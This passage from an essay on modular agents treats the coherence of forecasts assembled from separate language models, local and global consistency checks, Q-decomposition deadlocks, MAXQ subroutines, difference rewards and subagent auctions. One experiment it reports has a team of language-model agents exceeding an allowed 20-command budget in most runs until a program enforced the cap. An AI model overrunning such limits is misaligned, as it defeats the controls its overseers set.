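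Fodor, Sperber and Carruthers disagree about what a mind made only of modules could do, but that is a question about how minds work, not how to judge them. The dispute over coherence also remains in part. Before Lewis noticed that his three beliefs conflicted, each may have fitted the evidence he based it on, and every walk he took may have been sensible. He was still at fault if a mind's beliefs should together give a true picture of the world. If beliefs only have to guide action, the inconsistency mattered only if he might one day need those beliefs together, for instance to direct a visitor from the railway to Nassau Street by compass.

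## Whether consistent parts add up to consistent beliefs

Any two of Lewis's three beliefs about Princeton can be true together, but all three cannot. If three modules each stored one of them, every module would be consistent, and comparing any two would reveal no conflict. The inconsistency may do no harm while the agent uses the beliefs separately, but it can when the agent has to act on them together. We can use bets to measure that harm.

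### The price of two forecasts that cannot both be right

In the election example, one component gives one side a 0.6 probability of winning, and another component gives the other side 0.6. The agent therefore pays a bookmaker $1.20 for a pair of tickets that returns a dollar, losing 20 cents whichever side wins. If both components had answered 0.4, the bookmaker would buy the tickets from the agent for 80 cents and collect a dollar.

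Kotawala measures this kind of fault by the residual, the distance from the assembled forecast to the nearest coherent one. If exactly one side will win, a pair of probabilities is coherent only when the two add up to 1. The nearest such pair to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5), so the residual is

$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{(0.6-0.5)^2 + (0.6-0.5)^2} \approx 0.141$$

For the kinds of constraint used in the experiments, Kotawala proves that a bookmaker trading one-dollar tickets on $m$ questions can guarantee a profit of at most $\sqrt{m}\,\varepsilon^*$. Here the bound is 1.414 × 0.141, or 0.20, which is exactly the agent's loss.

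### When coherent parts guarantee a coherent whole

Suppose that the agent assembles its forecast by taking each answer from the one component responsible for that question. Let $M^{\boxtimes}$ be the set of forecasts that satisfy every component's own constraints, and let $M^*$ be the set of forecasts that also satisfy the constraints between components. Kotawala's theorem is that coherent components guarantee a coherent whole if and only if

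$$M^* = M^{\boxtimes}$$

In other words, the constraints between components must not rule out anything that the components' own constraints allow.

Suppose the bunny's FindFood module forecasts where the next food will appear, and its AvoidWolf module forecasts where the wolf will be. The food can appear on any square, including the wolf's. If FindFood assigns probability 0.3 to food appearing in the east and AvoidWolf assigns 0.5 to the wolf being there, we can treat the two events as independent and assign 0.15 to both happening. Doing this for every combination of squares produces a single probability distribution that agrees with both modules, so the bunny's forecasts are coherent.

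Suppose food never appears on the wolf's square. FindFood may be certain that the food will be on a particular square, while AvoidWolf is certain that the wolf will be on that same square. Each forecast is coherent, but they can't both be right. We can construct a similar case for any link by choosing a combination of answers that the link rules out but each component's own constraints allow, then making each component certain of its own part of that combination.

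The proof is sound when no two components answer the same question. But Kotawala also allows components to overlap, and then the formal condition doesn't guarantee that the whole agent is coherent. Suppose component A assigns probability 0.7 to rain and 0.3 to dry weather, component B assigns 0.6 to dry weather, and the agent takes its answer about dry weather from B. Both components are coherent, and the only constraint, that the probabilities of rain and dry weather add up to 1, lies within A. Yet the agent assigns 0.7 to rain and 0.6 to dry weather. The theorem still gives good practical guidance if we count a shared question as a link between components.

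The result follows quite directly from what coherence means, and Kotawala describes the mathematics behind it as classical. It is useful because it identifies where a designer has to check for conflicts, but it doesn't show how often coherent components will conflict.

### How often language models conflict

Kotawala tested this with 469 sets of linked questions and four language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B). Each model answered every question eight times. A program averaged each model's answers to each question and adjusted the averages so that the model's forecasts for each set were coherent. It then assigned each question to one of the models at random and kept only that model's answer. Four random assignments for each set gave 1,876 assembled forecasts. Any incoherence in them had to come from combining different models' answers.

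| How the questions are linked | Assembled forecasts that were incoherent |
|---|---|
| Several outcomes, exactly one of which will happen | 94% |
| An event and its opposite | 66% |
| Two events, and at least one of them happening | 43% |
| Two events, and both of them happening | 33% |

The order makes sense because the links in the first two rows fix an exact total for the probabilities, while those in the last two only set limits on them. The average residual ranged from 0.058 in the last row to 0.118 in the first.

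When Kotawala repeated the test in the first row with a stronger panel that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the average residual fell from 0.118 to 0.072, but 98 per cent of the forecasts were still incoherent.

The problem can also arise when the components are all the same model. When four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced the four models, 22 to 60 per cent of the average residual remained, depending on the type of link. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found the same problem when they asked fifteen models about the next day's return on a share, putting each question in a separate session. One model gave probabilities of 0.40 for a small fall, 0.38 for a small rise and 0.82 for a small change in either direction, which should have been 0.78, the sum of the first two. A bookmaker could guarantee an average profit of about 0.2 cents per dollar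 staked against the most coherent model and 20 cents against the least coherent. In further tests, the most coherent model's forecasts became less coherent when the questions linked two shares or included a news headline about the company.

In the most striking case, from a separate test by Kotawala, each specialist saw only one outcome. The full question was which kind of American AI start-up would have the largest stock-market launch in 2026: infrastructure, model labs, applications or everything else. The four specialists gave their outcomes probabilities of 0.39, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.71, which add up to 2.50, and the residual was 0.749.

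Kotawala calls each of these four answers well calibrated, but that can't be right if it means each was close to the true probability. The true probabilities of the four outcomes add up to 1, so the specialists' answers were too high by 1.5 in total. Coherence is a much weaker requirement than accuracy, since a single answer such as 0.73 can't be incoherent, however badly it fits the facts. If every component gave the true probabilities, the whole would be coherent. But components that have seen different evidence can conflict even when each has judged its own evidence well, as the two in the election example may have done.

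### What the incoherence costs

A bookmaker who knows all the agent's forecasts can guarantee a profit, but most agents don't face such a bookmaker. Kotawala therefore also measured how 1,770 assembled forecasts would have performed as bets on what later happened. One bettor divided a fixed stake among the outcomes in proportion to the agent's probabilities. Another did the same with the nearest coherent forecast. The first did worse by 0.115 per bet on a logarithmic scale, or about 11 per cent lower payoff on average. This loss is an average, not a certainty as in a Dutch book. The half of the forecasts with the smallest residuals showed no loss.

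The gap almost disappeared when the bettor used a rule that corrects incoherent probabilities. On the 1,252 bets with a single winning outcome, the gap fell from 0.168 to 0.006, which is indistinguishable from zero. The harm therefore depends on how the rest of the agent uses the forecasts. An arbitrator that corrects them before acting can prevent most of the harm, even if the components still conflict.

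### Repairs that failed, and one that worked at a price

Components can conflict more when they are better informed. Kotawala let each specialist search the web before answering, on 30 sets of outcomes, and the average residual rose from 0.260 to 0.283. The residual rose most on a question about the world's population in mid-2027. Every specialist found recent estimates of 8.1 to 8.2 billion and gave about 0.7 to its own bracket, so the total came to 2.22. The searches gave each specialist more evidence about its own outcome, but not about how much probability to leave for the others.

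Showing the specialists the full list of outcomes helped more, reducing the average residual from 0.235 to 0.090 in a test on 100 sets. A reminder that the probabilities must add up to 1 brought it to 0.081, which was not a significant further improvement. Asking another language model to reconcile the answers reduced the average from 0.214 to 0.028, but it made 7 of the 100 forecasts worse.

A planning model that could query the specialists repeatedly did better still. With GPT-5.5 as the planner, all 200 forecasts were coherent, but the agent needed 6.5 to 7 times as many calls to specialists. Moving the assembled forecast to the nearest coherent one needs no extra calls. When exactly one outcome must happen, this usually means subtracting the same amount from every probability, about 0.37 in the stock-market case. As Kotawala acknowledges, the comparison favours this method because the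 program is given the constraint, while the language models have to infer it from text.

Averaging is another way to avoid the conflict. Suppose both components in the election example answer both questions. The first gives the Republican 0.6 and the Democrat 0.4, and the second gives them 0.4 and 0.6. Taking one answer from each can produce (0.6, 0.6), which adds up to 1.2, but averaging the two forecasts gives (0.5, 0.5), which adds up to 1. This works for any set of constraints, because an average of coherent forecasts is always coherent.

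Averaging requires every component to forecast every outcome, so four specialists and four outcomes require 16 forecasts instead of 4. Encapsulated modules create a worse difficulty, because FindFood would have to forecast the wolf's position without any information about the wolf. It could coherently give each of the 25 squares a probability of 0.04. But if AvoidWolf detects the wolf to the north, averaging the two forecasts reduces the bunny's confidence in that position from 1 to 0.52. The designer must either accept that loss or give FindFood information about the wolf.

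Averaging also causes trouble when the agent learns something new, a point that *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) restates from older results. Suppose one component puts the chance that the wolf will howl at 80 per cent, and the chance that it is near if it howls at 100 per cent. Another component puts these chances at 20 per cent and 0 per cent. If the agent averages first, it gives a howl a 50 per cent chance and a howl from a nearby wolf a 40 per cent chance, so on hearing a howl it should be 80 per cent confident that the wolf is near. But if each component updates on the howl first, their answers are 100 per cent and 0 per cent, which average to 50 per cent. Although averaging makes the agent's beliefs coherent at any one time, an agent that plans to update each component before averaging is open to a set of bets, some made before the howl and some after, that guarantee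 it a loss.

### When no component has the missing information

Sometimes the agent as a whole doesn't know enough to act well, and combining its parts' answers can't help. Xin Heng, who works at the company Tote AI, gives an exact condition for this. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, writes $\Omega(x)$ for what a decision-maker observes when the world is in state $x$, and $C(x)$ for the actions that are valid in that state. A policy that always chooses a valid action exists if and only if, for every possible observation $y$,

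$$\bigcap_{x:\,\Omega(x)=y} C(x) \neq \varnothing$$

This means that all the states that look the same to the decision-maker must have at least one valid action in common.

Suppose that FindFood chooses the bunny's move and that the only invalid move is onto the wolf's square. If the wolf must be either east or north of the bunny, a step west is safe in both cases, so FindFood doesn't need the wolf's exact position. If the wolf could be on any of the four neighbouring squares, no move is safe in all four cases, and further reasoning can't guarantee a safe one. Encapsulation is therefore harmless for choosing a valid move when a single action is valid in every situation that the module can't distinguish.

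This follows because a policy that sees only $y$ must take the same action in every state that produces $y$, so that action must be valid in all of them. Conversely, if such an action exists for every $y$, the policy can choose it.

If $k$ states look the same and no action is valid in more than one of them, choosing at random succeeds with probability at most $1/k$ in the worst case. The policy takes each action with the same probability in all $k$ states, so its probabilities of success in them add up to at most 1, and at least one must be $1/k$ or less. The limit is less severe when the valid actions overlap. With the wolf on one of the four neighbouring squares, three of the four moves are safe, so a random move is safe 75 per cent of the time. Both proofs are correct, and Heng acknowledges that the underlying idea is older.

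Heng also proves that agents talking among themselves can't learn anything that their combined observations didn't already contain. In one experiment, a language model had to identify the current version of a setting from a log of 60 changes. It got all 40 tasks right with the full log. When the last entry was missing, three versions were equally consistent with the log, and the model got between 12 and 17 right, whether it reasoned for longer, worked with a second model as a checker or took a vote among five answers. It got all 40 right again when it was given a sentence naming the current version.

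This limit applies to what the whole agent has observed. It doesn't cover FindFood's lack of information about the wolf, because AvoidWolf could send it that information. When some part of the agent already has the fact that should decide its action, a failure to use that fact comes from how the agent is organised.

### Why checking pairs can miss a conflict

An agent may not notice that its modules' beliefs conflict, even when together they contain enough information to reveal it. Suppose one pair of modules agrees that A equals B, a second pair that B equals C, and a third pair that A differs from C. The three claims are inconsistent, although any two of them are compatible. Lewis's beliefs about the street and the railway had the same structure.

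Heng cites a theorem from database research in the early 1980s on when checking pairs of parts is enough to establish that the whole is consistent. If the overlaps between the parts form a tree, with no loops, local constraints that agree in pairs are also consistent as a whole. If there is a loop, they may not be. Checking larger groups of a fixed size is not enough either. For example, in a ring of ten modules where nine neighbouring pairs must match and the tenth must differ, any nine of these requirements can be met together, but all ten cannot.

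This limits Glymour's argument that scientists can secure global consistency by local checks. If particle theory connects with organic chemistry only through quantum theory, the connections form a chain, and checking each link is enough. If particle theory also connects with chemistry in some other way, the connections form a loop, and the three theories together could conflict even though both links pass.

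Heng tested this with language models that matched terms across several vocabularies about academic conferences. In such work, a chain of "same as" links may join two terms that one vocabulary treats as different, such as "author" and "author of paper". A single agent that saw all the vocabularies left no such conflicts in 40 tasks. When a separate agent handled each pair of vocabularies, 9 of the 40 combined results contained a conflict. Checking each pair separately missed all nine, but checking the whole network found them.

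To resolve the conflicts, the program reported each faulty chain to every agent responsible for part of it, and each agent removed its own link. The agents removed 47 links, although one well-chosen removal for each of the nine conflicts would have been enough, and the average accuracy score fell from 0.796 to 0.774. The study used only one model, and Heng designed both the tasks and the network check, so the rate of 9 in 40 may not hold for other systems.

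### What a repair needs to know

In the election example, the arbitrator needs only the two forecasts and the fact that exactly one side will win. It doesn't need the evidence behind either forecast, and the modules don't have to learn anything about each other. They can therefore stay fully encapsulated while the whole agent becomes coherent. This removes part of Doyle's dilemma, that a divided agent loses the efficiency it gains from being divided if its modules must check with one another, because here they send their answers only to the arbitrator.

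The repair also makes the forecast more accurate whoever wins. It lowers the sum of the squared errors from 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. Dragonevskiy extends this known result to partial repairs, in which the arbitrator enforces only some of the constraints. Partial repairs are useful because checking a large set of probabilities for full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. An arbitrator that has time to enforce only the simpler constraints still reduces the error, provided that those constraints are true.

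To do better than split the difference, the arbitrator needs some record of how reliable each component is. If the first component's forecast is based on polls and the second's is only a guess, the best forecast is probably 0.6 for the Republican and 0.4 for the Democrat, but the arbitrator can't work this out from the two numbers and the constraint. It could keep a record of reliability without giving either component access to the other.

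The arbitrator may also need the power to stop an action. In another of Heng's experiments, a team of three language-model agents was allowed 20 commands in total. The team exceeded the limit in all five runs when the agents couldn't see the running total, and in four out of five when they could. It stayed within the limit only when a program refused the twenty-first command or gave each agent its own quota. Similarly, correcting the arbitrator's forecast is of little use if a module can still act on its own old one.

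The hardest thing to supply is the list of constraints, which Kotawala's method requires in advance. Writing that list is easy for an election or for software whose components report their answers in a fixed format, but much harder for an agent whose beliefs may bear on one another in ways nobody has foreseen. No list drawn up in 1850, for example, would have linked the age of the sun to the origin of species. An arbitrator can enforce the links it has been given while the modules stay encapsulated, but some part of the agent has to draw on all their subjects to discover new links. Fodor's argument still applies to that part, even if every other part is a module.

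## Whether locally best choices add up to the best choice

An agent can have coherent beliefs and still act badly, because its parts must settle on one action. As the bunny's step north showed, an arbitrator can find a good compromise by adding up the subagents' scores for each move. But the scores usually concern the future as well as the next step, and then the move with the highest total may not be the best one.

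We can isolate this problem by assuming that the whole agent's reward is the sum of its subagents' rewards. This sets aside the harder case where the subagents' rewards can't be compared with each other and Arrow's theorem on combining rankings applies. The bunny fits the assumption well. Its two rewards add up to 1.1 when it eats, 0 on an uneventful step and −1.1 when the wolf catches it. Dividing these totals by 2.2 and adding 0.5 gives 1, 0.5 and 0, the scores that Simpkins and Isbell assign to the bunny as a whole.

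### Adding up scores for the future

In Q-decomposition, the design by Russell and Zimdars, the scores that the arbitrator adds up are Q-values, which each subagent learns for its own reward. To learn a Q-value, a subagent has to estimate what will happen after the next step, and there are two common ways to do this. Let $r_j$ be subagent $j$'s reward, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $s'$ the next state. Q-learning uses the next action that is best for the subagent itself:

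$$Q_j(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_j + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_j(s',a')\right]$$

Sarsa, whose name stands for "state, action, reward, state, action", uses the action $a'$ that the agent actually takes next:

$$Q_j(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_j + \gamma\, Q_j(s',a')\right]$$

An undivided learner can reach the best policy with either Sarsa or Q-learning. For subagents, the choice between them matters because the arbitrator may not take the action that a given subagent scores highest. Russell and Zimdars found that the whole agent reaches the best policy if its subagents use Sarsa but not, in general, if they use Q-learning.

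Sarsa works because all the subagents evaluate the same policy, the one the whole agent follows. Their Q-values therefore add up to the whole agent's Q-value $Q$ for that policy. Since the arbitrator always picks the action with the highest sum, the total satisfies

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

where $r$ is the total reward. The Q-values of the best policy satisfy this equation, and it has only one solution. (While it is learning, the agent must still try every action often enough and make fewer random moves as time goes on.)

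With Q-learning, each subagent evaluates a different policy, the one that it would follow if it were in charge. The total then contains a sum of maxima where it should contain the maximum of a sum, and

$$\sum_j \max_{a'} Q_j(s',a') \;\ge\; \max_{a'} \sum_j Q_j(s',a')$$

In the bunny's case, FindFood's highest score is 0.9, for east, and AvoidWolf's highest is 0.9, for west. These add up to 1.8, but the bunny can't go east and west at the same time, and no single move has a combined score above 1.6.

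### An agent that waits for ever

This overestimate can stop an agent from doing anything useful. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that can go to either of two goals or wait. Reaching either goal ends the episode. Suppose there are two subagents, each of which gets a reward of 1 at a different goal and nothing at the other, and the discount factor is 0.9, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one step later.

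Going to a goal has a combined score of 1. If the subagents use Q-learning, each gives waiting a score of 0.9, because it could reach its own goal on the next step. Waiting therefore has a combined score of 1.8, and the agent waits. Nothing has changed by the next step, so it waits again and never receives any reward.

For goals worth $r_1$ and $r_2$, waiting scores $\gamma r_1 + \gamma r_2$, and the better goal scores the larger of $r_1$ and $r_2$. The agent waits for ever if

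$$\gamma > \frac{\max(r_1, r_2)}{r_1 + r_2}$$

When the goals are equally valuable, the threshold is 0.5 for two goals and $1/n$ for $n$ goals, so an agent with ten goals would get stuck at any discount factor above 0.1.

Laroche and colleagues compare this to Buridan's ass, which is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it can't choose between food and water. But the agent can get stuck even when one goal is worth more than the other. If the goals are worth 3 and 1, it prefers waiting whenever the discount factor is above 0.75, and at 0.9 it does so by 3.6 to 3.

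Sarsa removes the problem. If the agent's policy is to wait forever, both subagents learn that waiting is worth 0, so the arbitrator sends the agent to a goal. Once the policy is to go to the first goal, the first subagent values waiting at 0.9 and the second at 0. The total of 0.9 is less than 1, so the agent goes immediately.

An agent can also get stuck when reaching one goal wouldn't rule out the others. In another example from Laroche and colleagues, the agent stands with a wall to its south and a piece of fruit two moves away to the north, the east and the west. It could collect all three. Each fruit is worth 1 to its own subagent. If the agent pushes against the wall, it stays where it is, and each subagent's score allows for a delay of one step. A move towards one fruit takes the agent further from the other two. The combined scores are

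$$\text{push against the wall: } 3\gamma^2 \qquad\qquad \text{move towards a fruit: } \gamma + 2\gamma^3$$

Pushing against the wall scores higher at any discount factor between 0.5 and 1. At 0.9 it scores 2.43, compared with about 2.36, so the agent pushes against the wall indefinitely. Both scores are too high, since even the quickest route round all three fruits is worth only about 1.88.

### Ways to prevent the deadlock

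Laroche and colleagues prove that this kind of deadlock can't occur in tasks where no action is ever worse for any subagent than losing a turn. This condition may hold in scheduling, if each subagent is responsible for one job and no step undoes work on the others. It doesn't hold in navigation, because a step towards one place is often a step away from another.

A designer can also lower the discount factor to prevent deadlock. If the agent can undo every action and no reward is negative, a discount factor of at most $1/(|\mathcal{A}|-1)$ is low enough, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. With four actions, the limit is one third. But a reward ten steps away then counts for less than a fifty-thousandth of its value, so the agent almost ignores distant goals.

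Alternatively, each subagent can score actions as if the whole agent will move at random afterwards. All the subagents then evaluate the same policy, so their scores add up correctly. However, the arbitrator chooses the best first step on the assumption that every later step will be random. Such an agent would refuse to cross a bridge, since a random walker would probably fall off.

Laroche and colleagues propose that each subagent evaluate what the arbitrator will actually do. This is the principle behind Sarsa, and they prove that it leads to the best policy when every subagent has the full state. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues later used a variant of Q-learning that also provably reaches the best policy and gives each subagent correct values. They wanted correct values so that people could see why an agent preferred an action, for instance because the action gave up some food for more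 safety. The inflated scores in the waiting example would be useless for this, because they include rewards the agent will never get.

In 2017 Laroche and colleagues tested these options on Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze with 76 positions, gaining 1 point for each piece of fruit and losing 10 points when it touches one of two ghosts. The full game has about 10²⁸ states. Each possible piece of fruit had a subagent that tracked only the player's position and whether that fruit was still there, so each of these subagents had 152 states.

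With Q-learning and a discount factor of 0.9, the player went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. It scored barely better than a simple undivided learner. With a discount factor of 0.4, it played almost perfectly. Subagents that assumed random moves rarely finished all the fruit. Subagents that predicted the arbitrator's choices did nearly as well as the Q-learning subagents with the 0.4 discount factor, and coped much better than them with random noise in the rewards, even when the variance of the noise was 100 times larger.

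The inflated scores do have one advantage, in that they can be easier to learn from few examples. In a separate test, Laroche and colleagues trained neural networks on 1,000 positions from a game with five pieces of fruit. An agent that had learned the true objective perfectly would have collected the fruit faster than one that had perfectly learned the sum of separate scores. With so few examples, however, the networks learned the separate scores more easily and did better with them. A limited learner may therefore do better with a slightly wrong target, provided the discount factor is low enough to avoid deadlock.

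### What subagents lose when they see only part of the state

The guarantee for Sarsa assumes that every subagent sees the full state, which is a lot to require of a modular agent. If FindFood and AvoidWolf both had the full map, each would need a table with 62,500 entries, for a total of 125,000, twice as many as an undivided learner needs. Russell and Zimdars point out that the subagents can sometimes manage with far fewer states and actions, depending on the task.

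FindFood is rewarded only for food, but it still needs the wolf's location as an input, because the wolf affects where the bunny will go next. Suppose there is food to the east and to the west, and the wolf spends half its time near the eastern food. Going east is worth 0.9 in future meals when the wolf is away, but only 0.3 when it is there, because the bunny will have to turn back. Going west is always worth 0.5. Without the wolf's location, FindFood can't distinguish the two situations, so it learns the average for east, 0.6. AvoidWolf does receive the wolf's location, but it gives both first steps the same score, because the bunny can still turn back in time. The bunny therefore goes east even when the wolf is there and west would be better.

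The bunny therefore always goes east and gets 0.6 on average. With the full state, it would go west whenever the wolf was near the eastern food and average 0.7. Each score is accurate given what its subagent can observe, and the arbitrator adds the scores correctly. The bunny still does worse than it could because AvoidWolf's score can't reflect that the wolf will make the bunny miss a meal.

Laroche and colleagues acknowledge this gap. A subagent with a partial view has to guess what the arbitrator will do, so their proof no longer applies, and learning might never settle. It always settled in their experiments, but that doesn't show it settled on the best policy.

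There is now an exact account of when separate values add up. Chen and Peng (2025), in *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement*, study systems in which each part has its own state, action and reward. They ask whether the value of the whole is exactly the sum of values that each depend on one part's state and action. For two parts, A and B, this holds for every choice of the parts' rewards if and only if we can write the system's transition probabilities as

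$$P_{AB} = \sum_j x_j\, P_A^{(j)} \otimes P_B^{(j)}, \qquad \sum_j x_j = 1$$

Each term describes A and B changing independently, and the weights $x_j$ combine these descriptions. Chen and Peng call such a system separable and any other system entangled, by analogy with quantum physics.

Parts can be correlated and still be separable. Two delivery robots might both be slow in wet weather and fast in dry weather, with the weather changing at random from one step to the next. Their speeds are correlated, but each robot's prospects depend only on its own position. Two taxi drivers who want the same passenger are not separable, because whether one gets the fare depends on where the other is.

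The values needn't add up exactly to be useful. Chen and Peng show that the error is small when the system is close to a separable one. For a common type of policy, which ranks the parts by a number calculated from each part's own state, the error grows no faster than the square root of the number of parts. If a fleet grows from 100 taxis to 10,000, its total value may increase a hundredfold, but the bound on the error increases only tenfold. This helps to explain why ride-hailing companies have done well by adding up values learned for individual drivers. The result is less reassuring for a bunny with two modules, and it concerns how accurately we can evaluate a given policy, not how to find the best one.

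### Leaving by the nearest door

In Q-decomposition the arbitrator chooses every move. Many agents instead give control to a subroutine, a module that acts until it has finished its own task. Thomas Dietterich's MAXQ method does this, dividing a task into a hierarchy of smaller tasks. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) describes a robot that starts in the left-hand room of a building and must reach a goal in the right-hand room. Each move has a reward of −1. One subroutine gets the robot out of the left-hand room, and another takes it from there to the goal.

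There are two doors. The best route to the goal has a total reward of −2 from the upper door and −6 from the lower door. Suppose the robot is four moves from the upper door and two from the lower. The exit subroutine finishes as soon as the robot is through either door, so its best policy is to use the lower door. The robot then earns a total reward of −8 for the whole trip, whereas it would have earned −6 by leaving through the upper door.

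Dietterich calls the robot's policy recursively optimal because each subroutine does its own task as well as possible, given how the subroutines below it behave. A hierarchically optimal policy is the best policy the hierarchy allows. It may still be worse than the best policy overall, since a hierarchy can rule out useful behaviour, for example by requiring the agent to finish one task before it starts another.

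A recursively optimal design can be much worse than slightly slow. In an earlier paper, *The MAXQ Method for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Dietterich considers a taxi whose trial ends with a reward of −5 if it hits a wall. If its destination is more than five moves away, the best policy for the navigation subroutine is to crash. Similarly, the robot may walk back and forth between the rooms forever if it can also move west and the second subroutine counts leaving the right-hand room as finishing.

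Designers accept these risks because a subroutine that ignores its context is reusable. A taxi can use the same navigation subroutine to fetch a passenger, deliver one or find fuel. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, explains that if a subroutine's values include everything that happens until the end of the main task, the agent can learn the best hierarchical policy but can't easily transfer the subroutine to another task.

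The exit subroutine needs little information to choose correctly. If it receives an additional reward of −2 for ending at the upper door and −6 for ending at the lower one, its best policy is also best for the whole trip. It doesn't need a map of the right-hand room, so it can stay encapsulated. But some other part of the agent has to find the two numbers. In 1995 Thomas Dean and Shieu-Hong Lin proposed that the agent start with guesses and correct them repeatedly. They proved that this method leads to a hierarchically optimal policy, but it can take as long as solving the problem without a hierarchy. Dietterich usually relied on the programmer to specify a large penalty for ending in the wrong place, which prevents crashes but doesn't help the robot choose between two acceptable doors.

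Marthi, Russell and Andre (2006), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, have the agent work out the numbers as it goes along. They divide the value of a choice $u$ in state $\omega$ into three parts:

$$Q(\omega,u) = Q_r(\omega,u) + Q_c(\omega,u) + Q_e(\omega,u)$$

$Q_r$ is the reward during the chosen action, $Q_c$ the reward from then until the subroutine ends, and $Q_e$ the reward after that. For a step towards the lower door the sum is −1 − 1 − 6 = −8, and for a step towards the upper door it is −1 − 3 − 2 = −6. MAXQ leaves out $Q_e$, so the lower door looks better.

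$Q_e$ is hard to learn directly because it can depend on almost anything that happens later. In Marthi and colleagues' design, the part of the program that calls a subroutine passes it a value for each state it might end in. The subroutine learns only how its choices affect where it ends. The agent can also leave out anything the subroutine cannot influence. A taxi driver who owns shares needn't think about the stock market when choosing a street, even if share prices affect how good the rest of the day will be.

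They tested the design on a simulated taxi with two possible passengers. A learner that ignored $Q_e$ learned a slightly worse policy because it too often took generous passengers to remote places, from which the taxi then had to return. The new design avoided this mistake and learned slightly faster than a method that learned $Q_e$ directly.

Schultink, Cavallo and Parkes (2008), in *Economic Hierarchical Q-Learning*, use the same information to set subsidies. The calling subroutine gives the one it calls a larger subsidy for ending in a more useful state. In one of their examples, a vehicle should refuel in the first room because it incurs a heavy penalty for each move without fuel in the second. A recursively optimal policy skips refueling and gets a total reward of −50, while the best policy refuels and gets 3. Learning with subsidies succeeded in their experiments, but they did not prove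 that it always would. They also programmed the subroutines to report their expected rewards truthfully.

### Paying each part for the difference it makes

Some systems have neither an arbitrator nor a calling subroutine, because each part controls its own actions. A designer can still try to give the parts rewards that make their separate choices good for the whole. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, propose paying each part the difference it makes. If $G(z)$ is the utility of the whole when its parts behave as $z$ describes, part $i$ receives

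$$g_i(z) = G(z) - G(z_{-i})$$

where $z_{-i}$ is the same description with part $i$'s behaviour replaced by a fixed default, such as doing nothing. Part $i$ can't change the second term, so any change in its behaviour that raises its own reward raises $G$ by the same amount.

Wolpert and colleagues tested this on a puzzle about a bar. Each of 168 simulated customers picks one of seven nights to attend. A night with $y$ customers has a value of $y e^{-y/6}$, which is highest at six customers. Because there are far too many customers for every night to be pleasant, the best arrangement is to have six on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, for a total value of about 13.2.

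If the customers on each night share its value equally, each has a reason to choose a less crowded night, so they spread out until 24 come every night. Nobody can then gain by switching, but every night is overcrowded and the total is only about 3.1. Suppose instead that each customer is rewarded for the difference they make to the total, and that six nights have six customers each while everyone else comes on the seventh. A customer who moves from the seventh night to one of the others lowers the total by about 0.03, so they do better to stay.

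In the simulations, customers with difference rewards reached the best arrangement. Customers who were each rewarded with the total value did less well, and those who shared each night's value did worst. The total is a poor signal for an individual because it also depends on what 167 others do. Customers need central communication to learn the total, but they can work out a difference reward from one night's attendance.

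The method assumes that changing one part's behaviour doesn't change what the others do later. If some customers copied others, a choice that was harmless when one person made it could be harmful once several had copied it. Wolpert and colleagues suggest putting parts that strongly affect one another in a group with a single shared reward. They also argue that it isn't enough to require that any change which benefits every part also benefits the whole, because each part may take steps that benefit only itself, and the system can then move quickly to the worst possible outcome.

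Difference rewards don't need to add up to the total. Suppose one camera covers ten squares and another covers eight, with five squares in common. Together they cover 13. Without the first camera the coverage would fall by five, and without the second by three, so the difference rewards add up to eight. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (2026) handles this overlap by adding the parts one at a time and crediting each with the coverage it adds. The first camera gets credit for ten squares and the second for three, which makes 13. But if each part then acts only on its own state, the system may be unable to follow the best policy.

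### When no part can improve the outcome alone

Even with perfectly designed rewards, the parts can settle on a poor combination of actions. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, give an example with two learners that share the same reward and see everything relevant. Each chooses a or b. The reward is 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b and 0 if they differ. If the first chooses a with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$, the average reward is

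$$J(p,q) = 2pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

Suppose both learners choose action a less than a third of the time. Each then does better by choosing b more often, since the other will probably choose b. They end up always choosing b for a reward of 1, although they would get 2 if both chose a. Difference rewards can't help, because a learner that switches to a on its own lowers the total from 1 to 0. A single learner that chose both actions would not have this problem.

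This gives the arbitrator in Q-decomposition a further advantage. It chooses one action for the whole agent, so the agent doesn't depend on several parts changing their behaviour at the same time. A designer who removes the arbitrator to reduce communication loses this advantage.

Some methods assume a condition that rules this problem out. *ICMAPE* (2026) assumes that the value of the joint action never falls when the score of any part's own action rises. Each part can then pick its own highest-scoring action, and together these make the best joint action. The example from Zhang and colleagues doesn't meet this condition. Switching from b to a raises the reward if the other learner chooses a and lowers it if the other chooses b, so no fixed pair of scores can rank a and b correctly in both cases.

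The problem is worse when the learners see only part of the state. Zhang and colleagues construct a second example of this kind, in which learning stops even though at least one learner could still improve the outcome by changing only its own policy.

They propose adding a reward for acting unpredictably. With a large enough bonus, and under some further conditions, they prove that learning approaches the best policy for the reward and bonus combined. If we add the bonus with a weight of 1 in the first example, both learners end up choosing a about 80 per cent of the time, wherever they started. Their average reward is then about 1.33, which is better than 1 but well below 2, because the bonus also rewards them for sometimes not choosing a. In this example, a designer could then gradually reduce the bonus until both always chose a, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this would work elsewhere.

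### Auctions among subagents

Parts can also use an auction to decide which of them acts next. In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) study an agent in which each subagent can perform one action. At every step the subagents bid for the right to act. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid (a Vickrey auction). The winner then receives any reward for its action, plus a payment based on the highest bid in the next auction.

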